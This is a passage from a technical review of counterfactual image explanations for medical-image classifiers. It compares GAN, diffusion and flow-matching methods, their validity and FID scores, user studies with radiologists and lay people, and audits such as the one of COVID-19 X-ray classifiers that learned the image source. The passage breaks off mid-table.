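CycleGAN may change images so little because the cycle loss is zero if both generators return their input untouched, so only the discriminators' loss favours a change. Mislabelled training images cannot explain the low validity here, because Singla and colleagues sorted CycleGAN's training images by the classifier's score, with 2,000 above 0.9 and 2,000 below 0.1. CycleGAN's smaller training set may partly explain it, since their own generator was trained on at least 25,000 X-rays for each diagnosis.

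Removing only the classifier term from the conditional GAN gives a cleaner comparison. Validity fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, no better than CycleGAN's, but the FID barely changed. For an enlarged heart, it went from 166 to 174 in one group of images and from 137 to 138 in the other. In this system, making the images valid did not make them less realistic.

The strict margin does not explain CycleGAN's result either. Singla and colleagues also divided the X-rays into five groups by original score and plotted each group's average score after alteration. With CycleGAN, the X-rays that began below 0.4 still averaged less than 0.5. With the conditional GAN, every group's average score rose steadily as the requested score increased.

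The context-aware reconstruction loss helped more with other hardware than with pacemakers. The detector found the other hardware again in 63% of the altered images with this loss and in 32% with a plain L1 loss. For pacemakers, the shares were 52% and 40%, and 19% with no reconstruction loss.

The detector's own errors probably make these scores too low. If it missed one device in five at random, a generator that preserved every pacemaker would score 80%, and a score of 52% would mean that about 65% of the pacemakers had been preserved. The measure also covers only devices, so it would not detect a change to the ribs around a pacemaker.

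In the deletion test, the conditional GAN's difference maps had a smaller area under the curve than the gradient-based saliency maps, so the marked regions contained something the classifier used. But a map that marks both fluid and a chest drain can do well in this test when the classifier uses only one of them, because the test soon deletes both. Singla and colleagues warn that an X-ray with many pixels removed no longer looks like an X-ray, and that the classifier behaves inconsistently on such images.

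### Changing the answer without a visible reason

The conditional GAN's high validity is less impressive than it looks, because the generator was trained with the gradient of $f$ to reach the requested score, which is what validity measures. A generator can reach that score by adding a faint pattern that has no meaning to a person, as an adversarial attack does.

Some methods guarantee validity outright. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, encode an image as a short code $z$ and repeatedly apply

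$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

until the classifier's score for the generated image $G(z)$ reaches the target. Every search that finishes produces a valid image by construction. What protects the user is the generator, which should be unable to draw meaningless noise. That protection is not complete, because CycleGAN's hidden patterns show that some generators can draw very faint signals when their training rewards it.

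*Looking in the mirror* describes a generator that changed the classifier's answer by adding noise too faint to see. The generator had been trained with an ordinary penalty on the pixel difference between the original and the counterfactual, so its images still looked like the original. The paper replaces this penalty with one that keeps distances between images in proportion to distances between the classifier's internal features. Its method, Mirror-CFE, generates images directly from those features.

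They also proposed a test that blurs each counterfactual slightly and measures validity again. Blurring should destroy a fine pattern but leave a real change in shape intact. The table shows validity before and after the blur for an adversarial attack (PGD), two GAN methods (ExpGAN and C3LT) and Mirror-CFE.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.00 → 0.74 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
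| ExpGAN | 1.00 → 0.61 | 0.99 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.50 |
| C3LT | 1.00 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

On the digits, blurring reduced the validity of the GAN methods about as much as that of the adversarial attack. This is a bad sign for the GAN methods, but blurring can also change the classifier's prediction by smearing a thin stroke that was a genuine part of the edit. Blurring real images of the target class would show how often this happens.

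The blur test failed on the blood cells, since the attack's images stayed valid after blurring. Mirror-CFE describes some of its own clothing and blood-cell images as adversarial, yet those sets scored 0.99 after blurring, so broad, faint shading can evidently pass the test.

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, in which a network learns the direction and speed at which each pixel should change to carry an image from one class to another. Sevellec and colleagues used it to explain two classifiers of small colour photographs, an ordinary one and a robust one trained to resist small perturbations. Validity was lower for the robust classifier (83.5%, against 100% for the ordinary one), but the FID against real images of the target class was better (55.7, against 62.5). They interpret this to mean that the robust classifier is not open to the small changes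 that help to alter an ordinary classifier's answer, so the image has to change substantially and visibly.

FID does not reliably detect such patterns. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) reports an FID of 50 for a plain gradient search on the pixels of handwritten digits and 91 for a generative method, although a person would find the generative method's digits far easier to read. Perhaps the gradient search changed the images too little to affect the averages used to calculate FID.

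### Asking a second classifier

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed a check that relies on adversarial patterns being specific to one network. They train a second classifier, which they call the oracle, and count how often it agrees with the first about the altered images. They tested three methods this way, none of them a GAN. The validity column gives results for photographs of faces, where the task was to add or remove make-up. The last two columns give the oracle's agreement on the images that had changed the first classifier's answer.

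| Method | Validity, faces | Agreement, faces | Agreement, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on pixels | 96% | 83% | 73% |
| Gradient search guided by an autoencoder | 81% | 33% | 38% |
| Invertible generative network | 99% | 90% | 93% |

The most realistic method scored highest on both datasets, as one would hope. But on faces, the plain gradient search reached 83%, only 7 points lower, with changes that Hvilshøj and colleagues regard as adversarial-like. Patterns that fool one network often fool another, especially when both were trained on the same data.

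The score also depends on the second classifier. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of the same digits and trained new networks for that scale, agreement for the gradient search dropped from 73% to 48%, although the best method still ranked first.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses a committee of other classifiers as a cheap replacement for human experts and reports two scores. The first is how often the committee and $f$ agree across all the altered images. An unchanged image does well on this score because the committee and $f$ will usually agree on its original class. The second is the share of altered images that the committee assigns to the requested class, and an unchanged image would do badly on it.

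A more basic weakness of testing explanations with a second classifier is that the test shows whether an alteration affects another network, not whether $f$ used the altered feature. Suppose $f$ detects chest drains and the second classifier detects fluid. An altered X-ray without the drain correctly explains $f$, but it fails the test because the second classifier still detects fluid. If both classifiers rely on the drain, the same image passes, and a user may conclude that the alteration shows the disease.

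The second classifier also makes mistakes. *Imagining Alternatives* (2025), which generates three-dimensional brain scans from text descriptions, uses a separate classifier to check whether a scan shows the requested condition. On real scans, this classifier was right 96.5% of the time about the severity of multiple sclerosis, but only 83.3% of the time about Alzheimer's disease. The paper treats any lower accuracy on generated scans as a sign that they do not match the request. The classifier's own errors could also explain the drop, because it misclassifies one in six real scans for Alzheimer's disease and generated scans may have an unfamiliar texture.

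When a dataset has several labels for each image, Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier for each label and measuring how much its prediction changes. Adding make-up to a face should change the prediction for lipstick but leave the prediction for smiling mostly unchanged. For the X-rays, a drain classifier would reveal whether a generator was removing drains along with the fluid. Training it would require labels for the drains, and the result would still not show whether $f$ responds to them.

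### Random weights, exchanged classifiers and retraining

Another check replaces the classifier's trained weights with random numbers. This erases what it learned, so an explanation of the classifier should change too. Guided backpropagation does badly on this check.

VA-GAN would fail the check, since $f$ plays no part in its training, and so would a CycleGAN whose images are sorted by their labels. The check takes a lot of computation for a conditional GAN, because each new classifier requires a new generator. Its simplest form may also be impractical, because a random network often gives nearly the same score to every image, which would leave most of the ten score bins without training examples. Randomising only the last few layers, or replacing the classifier with another trained one, would be easier.

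Passing the check proves only that the explanation depends on the weights. Adversarial noise depends on them entirely and would pass with ease.

Sevellec and colleagues also tested CounterFlow on a altered version of the classifier. They removed the step that normalises its input, which lowered its accuracy on the photographs from 94.8% to 86.3%. CounterFlow still reached 100% validity, and its FIDs stayed within two points of their earlier values. They consider this a strength because they think a counterfactual method should not depend on the particular classifier. But if the images are meant to explain the classifier, the result is ambiguous. The two classifiers may respond to the same features, in which case the images should be similar, or the method may mostly reproduce differences between the classes regardless of the classifier.

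The second possibility has some support. CounterFlow without its classification loss, trained only to convert images from one class to another, still changed the classifier's answer for 68.9% of the photographs. The classifier had been used to sort the training images into classes, but played no other part in the network's training.

Training a new classifier on the generated images tests whether they contain real signs of the class. An altered image labelled "6" should help the new classifier if it has the features of a 6, but should harm it if the image is a 5 with invisible noise, because the label is then wrong. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LeapFactual* with photographs of ten types of galaxy. They generated two kinds of counterfactual for a classifier trained on a fifth of the data. For the ordinary kind, they stopped altering the image once the classifier's answer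 changed, and for the kind they call reliable, they continued further into the new class.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the data | 81.1% |
| A fifth of the data, with ordinary counterfactuals | 79.7% |
| A fifth of the data, with reliable counterfactuals | 82.4% |
| All the data | 85.3% |

The reliable images closed about 31% of the gap in classifier performance between the small training set and the full one. The ordinary images made the classifier worse, and adding more of them did not help.

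Retraining on the generated images is a poor test of explanations, though, because it penalises ordinary counterfactuals for being bad examples of the class. These counterfactuals lie near the weak classifier's own boundary, including the places where that boundary is wrong, and someone auditing the classifier would want to see those places. Retraining can also reward a shortcut. If drains accompany fluid in both the training and the test data, generated X-rays with drains will help the new classifier for the same reason that drains helped the old one.

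### GANs against diffusion and flow models

GANs have mostly done worse than newer methods in recent comparisons. Sevellec and colleagues compared CounterFlow with C3LT and FastDiME on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as frogs and ships. FastDiME uses the classifier's gradient to steer a diffusion model.

| Method | Validity | FID to the target class | FID to the original class |
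|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT (GAN) | 99.0% | 115.0 | 153.4 |
| CounterFlow (flow matching) | 100% | 62.5 | 117.0 |

CounterFlow needed less than half as much computation per image as C3LT and about a twelfth as many parameters. C3LT learns a separate transformation for each pair of classes, so the number of transformations grows quickly with the number of classes. FastDiME changed the classifier's answer as requested for only 16% of the images and used about 900 times as much computation as CounterFlow.

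Both FIDs improved, so CounterFlow did not gain realism simply by leaving the images unchanged. But the table covers only one GAN method, from 2022, and FastDiME's result is weak evidence about diffusion in general. FastDiME relies on an existing model built for natural images, and its validity of 16% may mean that it was poorly suited to these tiny photographs.

On handwritten digits, CounterFlow reached a validity of 99.6%. LeapFactual, which also uses flow matching, stayed closer to the original class but further from the target. The FIDs for the digits may be misleading, because Sevellec and colleagues computed them from the features of the classifier under study. An adversarial pattern that pushes those features towards the target class would improve both the FID and the validity.

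Cao and colleagues compared methods on a version of the digit dataset that includes measurements of each digit's shape. LeapFactual obtained the requested answer for 98.7% of the images, against 94.2% for a conditional generative model and 82.8% for a search through a VAE's codes. It also changed the digits less, with a relative error in area of 0.17, against 0.26 for the conditional model. Cao and colleagues place Progressive Exaggeration in the same family as the conditional model, but they did not test it directly here.

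Mirror-CFE also did better than the two older GAN methods in its own paper's comparison. Its first counterfactuals for handwritten digits had an FID of 3.3, against 9.0 for C3LT and 26.2 for ExpGAN. Mirror-CFE has a discriminator too, so this result is not evidence against adversarial training. The main differences are that it uses the classifier itself as the encoder and controls which details of the original reach the generator.

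Medical comparisons between whole systems are hard to interpret because the systems differ in many ways. *MedDiME* (2026) reduces these differences among diffusion methods by testing them on photographs of skin lesions with the same type of classifier, diffusion backbone and number of steps. It reports the FID, two measures of similarity to the original, the share of images whose predicted class changed and the average difference in the classifier's output. Its diffusion model works on compressed images, which made training 4 to 10 times faster and avoided the 40 to 80 hours that a model working on pixels needed.

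### The generator's share of the explanation

In September 2026, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objected that GANs, diffusion models and flow models all use one opaque network to explain another. The user cannot tell whether a change in the altered image comes from the classifier's decision boundary, from what the generator has learned about how such images look, or from an accident of the optimisation.

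When Sevellec and colleagues followed single images along CounterFlow's path, the classifier's answer usually changed early, and the rest of the path made the image a more convincing member of the new class. Much of the visible difference was therefore not needed to change the answer. In an example from Goldwasser and Hooker, a classifier gave a handwritten 6 a probability of only 0.15 of being a 6. Encoding and decoding the digit without editing it raised this to 0.27, and the finished counterfactual scored 0.70. The autoencoder's redrawing therefore accounted for more than a fifth of the total increase.

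The proposed alternative has no generator and builds the counterfactual from regions that the classifier is known to use.

1. A program called ReX takes images that $f$ classifies as diseased and covers parts of them in many combinations. For each image it finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis when everything else is covered. A stricter version also requires that covering those pixels changes the diagnosis.
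2. For a scan that $f$ classifies as healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased image and looks up its set of pixels.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, by default at the centre of the region found in the diseased one, and moves the brightness values inside it step by step towards those of the diseased pixels. It runs $f$ after each step.
4. If the answer does not change within a set distance from the original, it tries a larger rectangle. After a success it smooths the outline.

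The procedure gives the same result every time. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it would work on a vendor's server that provides no gradients. A doctor can also choose where to place the rectangle, to test whether a change in one structure is enough.

The paper compared this method with Mertes and colleagues' GANterfactual and with a diffusion method, MoPaDi, on 560 brain-scan slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions. A counterfactual counted as successful only if it changed the classifier's answer and stayed within a given distance of the original on LPIPS, a scale designed to match human judgements of similarity. With the stricter sets of pixels, the method succeeded for 85% of the brain slices at a distance of 0.25. For the skin lesions, it succeeded for 67% at a distance of 0.48. At looser limits, GANterfactual and MoPaDi changed the answer for more of the skin images than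 this method did.

GANterfactual changed the classifier's prediction for most brain slices, but it altered the images heavily. Measured pixel by pixel, every image it generated was at least as far from its original as the 99th percentile of distances between slices in the dataset. Its outputs also resembled one another much more than the originals did, which suggests that the GAN had partly collapsed. GANterfactual ran with the default settings of its public code, which Mertes and colleagues had developed for chest X-rays, so better tuning might have made the comparison fairer.

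The success measure also favours the new method, much as validity favours a GAN trained on the classifier. The procedure starts with small changes and stops when the distance grows too large, so it optimises the quantity the comparison depends on.

Outside influences remain even without the generator. ReX finds which pixels matter by running $f$ on partly covered images, which are unlike those seen in ordinary practice. The method copies only brightness values from the diseased image, sorted and without duplicates, so it loses the lesion's shape and texture. If a classifier recognises melanoma by its jagged border, a patch with the right brightness may change the answer for some other reason. The paper argues that an audit does not need realistic images, since a classifier that calls a meaningless patch a tumour has a fault worth finding. That is reasonable for a developer looking for faults,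 but the patch is less useful to a doctor who wants to know why the classifier reached its answer on a real scan, because it was not in that scan.

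## User studies with clinicians and lay people

Automatic scores cannot measure what a person learns from a counterfactual image, so some researchers have tested their images on radiologists, medical trainees and paid online workers. Different studies measure whether people like or trust an explanation, can name the feature that changed, or can predict the classifier's output on new images.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. If an effusion classifier detects only drains, and a generator explains it by removing both the drain and the fluid from an X-ray, a doctor might find the altered image convincing and correctly report that the fluid has gone. The doctor would then wrongly expect the classifier to find no effusion in an X-ray with a drain but no fluid.

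### Liking an explanation

Singla and colleagues surveyed 12 radiology residents about a classifier that detects an enlarged heart. Each resident examined six X-rays, two with classifier scores above 0.8, two between 0.4 and 0.6, and two below 0.2. The residents gave their own diagnosis and then saw the classifier's decision without an explanation. They then saw three explanations in random order: a saliency map, a video loop of two CycleGAN images, and a video of the conditional GAN's images changing gradually from a negative to a positive decision. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood the system's assessment. At the end, they chose the most helpful explanation.

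| Explanation | Understanding (average of 72 ratings) | Share of "most helpful" choices, as printed in the table of results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | 0.05 |
| Saliency map | 3.31 | 0.18 |
| CycleGAN | 3.24 | 0.16 |
| Conditional GAN | 3.72 | 0.24 |

Only the conditional GAN scored significantly higher on understanding than no explanation (p = 0.018). Its lead over the saliency map and CycleGAN was not significant. The residents always rated the classifier's decision without an explanation first, and may have rated it low to leave room for higher ratings later. The statistical test treated all 288 ratings as independent although they came from 12 people, which makes the p-value less reliable.

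For helpfulness, the paper's text reports that 57% of the responses chose the conditional GAN, but the table gives 0.24. The 57% is probably correct. The residents had to choose one of the three explanations or "none", so the four shares should add up to 1. The printed shares add up to 0.63, but with 0.57 in place of 0.24 they add up to 0.96. The table may show the overall average where the conditional GAN's share should be, since the average of 0.05, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.57 is exactly 0.24. The 57% also fits better with the F value of 21.5 that Singla and colleagues report. A share of 0.57 would produce an F value of about 25, whereas the printed shares would produce about 3.5.

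The residents' comments show that people can feel they understand a classifier without knowing how it works. In 23 of the 72 responses to the decision alone, residents explained their understanding by saying that the decision was correct or by assuming that the system reasoned as they did. Some thought that it compared the width of the heart with that of the chest, as radiologists do to diagnose an enlarged heart, although nothing on the screen indicated this.

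Residents rated the CycleGAN images as more like real X-rays (4.55 against 4.24) and more like the same patient (4.51 against 4.14). But they agreed less that the changes were related to an enlarged heart (2.83 against 3.46), and in 23 responses they said they could hardly see any change. All three differences were significant.

Under both GAN methods, 17 responses mentioned changes in density, windowing (the range of brightness on display) or other properties unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned these as shortcuts. But the generators could also have copied them from the training images, as they could with chest drains. Changing the brightness of real X-rays and running the classifier on them would show whether brightness affects its output.

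Mertes and colleagues tested GANterfactual on lay people recruited online. Of the 118 participants whose data they analysed, only eight had any experience in health care. Each participant saw one kind of explanation for a pneumonia classifier, either GANterfactual's images, a LIME map or an LRP map. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights the segments that mattered most. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) traces the classifier's output back through its layers to the pixels.

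Participants who saw counterfactuals were more satisfied with their explanations than those who saw LRP maps ($d = 0.70$) or LIME maps ($d = 0.64$), where $d$ is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The counterfactual group also trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did ($d = 0.58$), but not significantly more than the LIME group. The size of the difference from the LIME group is unclear because the paper reports a t value of −0.29 with a p-value of 0.07, when a t value that small would give a p-value of about 0.77. The LIME group trusted the system about as much as the counterfactual group did but predicted its decisions much less accurately, so Mertes and colleagues concluded that the LIME group's trust might not be justified.

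### Naming what changed

StylEx changes one feature of an image at a time, and a user study tested whether people could recognise the features it finds. Users saw two animations of one feature changing, then picked which of two more animations showed the same feature. They were right 98% of the time for a classifier of age, 96% for gender, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for sick and healthy leaves, compared with 50% for guessing. Other users described the main change in one to four words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the leading feature of the age classifier.

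The result for leaves shows that people can recognise a feature without the classifier relying on it much. Users did almost as well (91%) with features from an older method, which trained its generator without the classifier, as with those from StylEx. Yet changing up to ten of the older method's features altered the classifier's answer for only 15% of the images, compared with 91% for StylEx. The two attempts to replicate StylEx, with 30 and 54 people, also tested recognition, which does not show how much a feature matters to the classifier.

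To test Progressive Exaggeration with people, Singla and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Eight workers judged each item, and the majority vote counted as the answer. In one task, they saw two altered versions of a face and chose the one that looked younger or was smiling more. They were right 94% of the time for age and 89.5% for smiling when the images came from opposite ends of the range, and 73% and 66% when the images could be closer together.

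Another task was to say whether age, smile, hairstyle or beard was changing. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, but it ranged from 99% for smiles to 50% for fringes, which changed very subtly. These results show that the changes are visible. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues object in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) that identifying a smile this way is too simple to measure insight into the model.

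Doctors can judge whether a feature makes medical sense as well as whether it is visible. Atad and colleagues asked radiologists to list the typical signs of three diseases and then look for those signs in altered versions of ten healthy X-rays. They concluded that the main directions found by their search help identify clinically relevant features. In *Real World Relevance of Generative Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran a case study with one board-certified radiologist. Changing individual numbers in the internal code of their GAN-based model could reverse a pneumonia classifier's prediction. With the radiologist's help, they identified some of the resulting features as clinically informative and others as possible spurious correlations.

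A second radiologist might have sorted the features differently, and medical judgement cannot establish which features the classifier uses. But a feature that looks wrong to a radiologist is worth testing directly, for example by editing only that feature in real X-rays.

Newer studies often rely on similar judgements. *DEXTER* (2025) explains classifiers with diffusion-generated images and written reports. In its study, 100 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether a generated image matched the region of a real photograph that the classifier attended to, for example in colour, shape or texture. They also rated from 1 to 5 how well each of four reports reflected the presence or absence of gender bias. Both tasks measure whether people can read the explanation, without requiring them to predict the classifier's output.

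### Predicting the classifier

Mertes and colleagues asked participants to predict a classifier's answers for 12 X-rays, six of which it had labelled correctly and six incorrectly. Someone who diagnosed every X-ray perfectly and assumed that the classifier did the same would have predicted only half its answers. For each X-ray, participants first gave their own diagnosis, because a pilot study had shown that people often project their own reasoning onto the system. They then predicted the classifier's answer with the help of a slider that blended the X-ray into its explanation, and afterwards learned the actual answer.

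The counterfactual group made much better predictions than the LRP group ($d = 1.47$) and the LIME group ($d = 1.55$). If the scores in each group are normally distributed with equal spread, an effect of 1.47 means the average member of the counterfactual group did better than about 93% of the LRP group. Participants in the counterfactual group were also more confident, but only in the predictions they got right.

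However, the counterfactual could reveal the classifier's answer, because it shows the X-ray changing towards the class that the classifier did *not* choose. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier must have classified the original as pneumonia, and if they become cloudier, it must have classified it as normal. A participant who understood this rule could predict most answers without knowing how the classifier would treat an X-ray shown alone. The LIME and LRP maps gave no comparable clue, since they marked important areas without showing which way to change them. The large effects therefore show that lay people can read a counterfactual, but are weaker evidence of what they learned from it.

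Participants' written answers offer some evidence that they did learn. After the 12 predictions, Mertes and colleagues asked them what the classifier uses to predict pneumonia and healthy lungs. Annotators gave points to answers that mentioned opacity (cloudiness) or clarity. The counterfactual group scored higher than the LRP group ($d = 0.85$) and the LIME group ($d = 0.66$), whose members more often named organs or regions such as the abdomen. But the annotators treated opacity as the correct answer because it defined the pneumonia class in the training data. If the classifier had relied partly on a shortcut, a participant who noticed it would have lost points.

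The study also had no group without an explanation, so the gap could come partly from maps that confused people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that supports this possibility and avoids giving participants the answer. It had 1,150 Mechanical Turk participants, about 30 per condition, and used three sets of images. Participants saw explanations for five training images, then predicted the classifier's output on seven new ones. Those shown uninformative explanations predicted worse than those shown none.

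None of the GAN studies used this design, in which people first learn from explanations and then predict without them.

### Counterfactuals against a page of examples

People can also learn about a classifier by looking at ordinary images alongside its predictions, which requires no generator. Sixt and colleagues compared counterfactuals with this simpler method. They drew pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Leg position distinguishes the animals, but the researchers also made body colour and block shape partly predictive. They could then change one feature at a time and measure its effect on the classifier.

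One group of participants saw rows of counterfactuals, a second saw a grid of 50 unaltered images sorted into five columns by the classifier's score, and a third saw sets of images with highlighted regions that represented "concepts" inside the network. Everyone then said whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier. This was harder than naming what changed, because the correct answers depended on the classifier. The researchers collected 240 responses and analysed 192, after excluding people who had misunderstood the task or pasted the same answer repeatedly.

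| Feature | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 100% | 85.9% |
| Body colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background colour (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not significant (p = 0.441). The concept group scored 32.2%, far worse than either. Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, the kind of shortcut an auditor would look for. Many grid users missed it because they expected every image to fit the rule, and dismissed colour once they saw blue animals of both kinds. But counterfactuals also led more people to believe that the background mattered.

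Sixt and colleagues traced participants' errors about the background to the images, where its colour changed slightly along the rows, by 0.045 on average compared with 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. They were partly right, since changing only the background reversed the classifier's prediction for 2.6% of images, compared with 3.9% for block shape. But the background's effect had no consistent direction, so the researchers counted it as irrelevant.

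These counterfactuals came from the classifier itself, an invertible network, rather than from a GAN. The researchers changed the classifier's internal features and converted them exactly back into an image, so no second network could introduce other changes. A GAN trained separately from the classifier has more opportunity to alter irrelevant features, so its images might mislead people more often. They might also be easier to read, and only a direct comparison could show how the two methods differ in practice. Sixt and colleagues published their materials and estimated that testing one new method against the grid would cost about £1,400, which is little compared with the cost of developing a new GAN.

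### Whether a realistic image can mislead

A doctor who already assumes that a classifier measures the heart will probably find an image with a larger heart convincing. If the generator changed the heart too, the image will seem to confirm the assumption even when the classifier responded to a pacemaker or a faint pattern instead.

In one study, counterfactual videos made radiologists more confident in a classifier without clearly helping them spot its mistakes. For *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists with 2 and 12 years of experience rated their confidence in 240 positive predictions, half of them false. They saw each prediction once with three gradient-based saliency maps and once with a short video made with Gifsplanation, an autoencoder method. With the video, their confidence rose by 0.15 on a five-point scale for correct predictions (p =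 0.01) and by a non-significant 0.04 for false ones.

The gap between these two changes, 0.11 points, matters most for safety. If the ratings are independent, its standard error is about 0.09, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The videos helped most with masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. In some of these cases the classifier had mistaken a port (a device implanted under the skin) for a mass, and the video revealed the error by shrinking the port. One radiologist also came to suspect that the classifier was detecting a collapsed lung from the chest tube. A counterfactual can therefore expose a prediction made for the wrong reason when the generator alters something a doctor knows is irrelevant.

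If the generator alters only what the doctor expects, nothing in the image warns the doctor of a problem, and greater realism makes other flaws harder to notice. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a test of realism with seven ophthalmologists and a group of AI experts. In each trial, participants saw two real images and one generated image of the same class and had to find the generated one. A generator succeeds in this test when experts cannot identify its images, but those experts then also could not tell from an image's appearance that the generator had added a change of its own.

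Progressive Exaggeration's Mechanical Turk experiment also included a task on bias. Singla and colleagues showed workers images that explained their two smile classifiers, the gender-biased one and the balanced one, and asked whether only the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender. Workers chose "smile and gender" for only 12.5% of the biased classifier's images. The paper reports an accuracy of 93.75% because it counts "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers. If "smile and gender" were correct for the biased one, the accuracy would be 56.25%, compared with 50% for always answering "smile".

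Most of the altered faces kept their apparent gender, so even careful workers could have missed the bias. Someone who looked at a few of these images could reasonably conclude that the biased classifier responded only to smiles. Singla and colleagues add that the bias is much easier to see when the images for both classifiers are side by side, but that in practice nobody would have an unbiased classifier for comparison.

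None of these studies gave people a realistic explanation made for a different classifier. A researcher could train one classifier to detect fluid and another to detect drains, make counterfactuals for each, and give half the participants the wrong set. If both groups reported the same understanding but the misinformed group predicted the classifier's outputs less accurately, that group would have accepted a false explanation. Realism alone may not be enough to convince people. The residents in Singla's survey rated CycleGAN's images as the more realistic, yet reported hardly more understanding with them than with no explanation, often because they could see no change.

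## Audits of medical-image classifiers

Audits aim to identify the features an existing classifier relies on when none were deliberately planted in the data. Counterfactual images can suggest candidates, such as a larger heart or a text marker in the corner of an X-ray. To confirm a candidate, an auditor has to change only that feature in real images and rerun the classifier, or change the classifier's training data. Four audits published between 2020 and 2024 differ in how much they confirmed in these ways.

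### Heart size and the corners of the lungs

Singla and colleagues audited a classifier they had trained on 198,000 frontal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection. Their conditional GAN altered X-rays to change the classifier's answer, and they checked whether these alterations also changed the signs that radiologists look for.

A cardiothoracic ratio above 0.5 indicates an enlarged heart. The ratio is the width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. A segmentation network outlined the heart and lungs in each X-ray, and the ratio was calculated from the outlines.

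The sign of pleural effusion is that fluid blunts the costophrenic angle, the normally sharp corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall. Measuring the angle requires an expert to mark three points on each X-ray. Singla and colleagues instead trained a detector to score how healthy the corner looks. Its healthy examples came from X-rays whose reports described the lungs as clear, so it may respond to clear lungs in general as well as to a sharp corner.

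They measured both signs in real X-rays and in altered versions that had moved from one end of the classifier's scale to the other.

| X-rays | Average heart-to-chest ratio | Average score for a healthy corner |
|---|---|---|
| Real, classifier score below 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| The same X-rays, altered to score above 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Real, classifier score above 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| The same X-rays, altered to score below 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

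All four changes go in the expected direction. To check that they were not due to chance, Singla and colleagues used a paired t-test, which compares each X-ray with its own altered version, so differences between patients cancel out. If $d_i$ is the ratio in the $i$-th original minus the ratio in its altered version, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n} ,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the $n$ differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation. For the 514 X-rays that began with a high score for an enlarged heart, the average difference was 0.14 and the standard deviation 0.12, which gives $t \approx 26$. A value beyond about 2 in either direction would already be significant at the usual 5% level.

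The other three comparisons contain errors. Their printed $t$ values (−4.4, 5.9 and −6.7) are closer to zero than the printed averages and standard deviations imply (about −7.5, 8.7 and −10.4), and one average lies outside its own confidence interval. All of these $t$ values are significant, so the errors do not affect whether the signs changed.

Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on clinically relevant features. The test supports only the weaker claim that the generator changes these features when it changes the classifier's output. As with the chest drains, the discriminator would favour a larger heart even if the classifier did not use heart size, because hearts are larger in real high-scoring X-rays. A classifier that detected heart disease from another feature common in these patients, such as the type of X-ray, could produce the same shift. Patients too ill to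 stand often have their X-rays taken in bed from front to back, which also makes the heart look bigger.

The averages for effusion are another reason for doubt. The corner score differs by 0.27 between the low-scoring and high-scoring groups of real X-rays, but by only 0.05 between the altered groups, although the classifier still scores one altered group below 0.2 and the other above 0.8. Either the classifier was responding mostly to something else in the altered images, or the detector works poorly on them. The heart ratio differs almost as much between the altered groups (0.08) as between the real ones (0.10).

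Measuring the same signs in images from a GAN trained without the classifier would show how much of the shift comes from the data. Widening the heart in real X-rays would test the classifier directly. Singla and colleagues edited real X-rays in two other tests. Painting over pacemakers showed that the classifier did not rely heavily on them as a shortcut, and the deletion test showed that it used something in the regions marked by the difference maps. Neither test changed the size of the heart, so the evidence for the claim about heart size comes only from generated images.

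### COVID-19 classifiers that learned the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with almost perfect accuracy. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, includes an audit of such classifiers that DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee first released as a preprint in 2020.

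Many groups had trained their classifiers on COVID-19 images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources could serve as a shortcut. DeGrave rebuilt a typical dataset from 112,120 pre-pandemic X-rays from a US hospital and 408 X-rays collected mostly from figures in scientific articles. The sources of a second dataset also differed, although both were in the Valencia region of Spain. Its negative images came from a single hospital and its positive images from several, at a later time.

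Classifiers trained on either dataset did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from the other dataset.

| Training data | AUC, same sources | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
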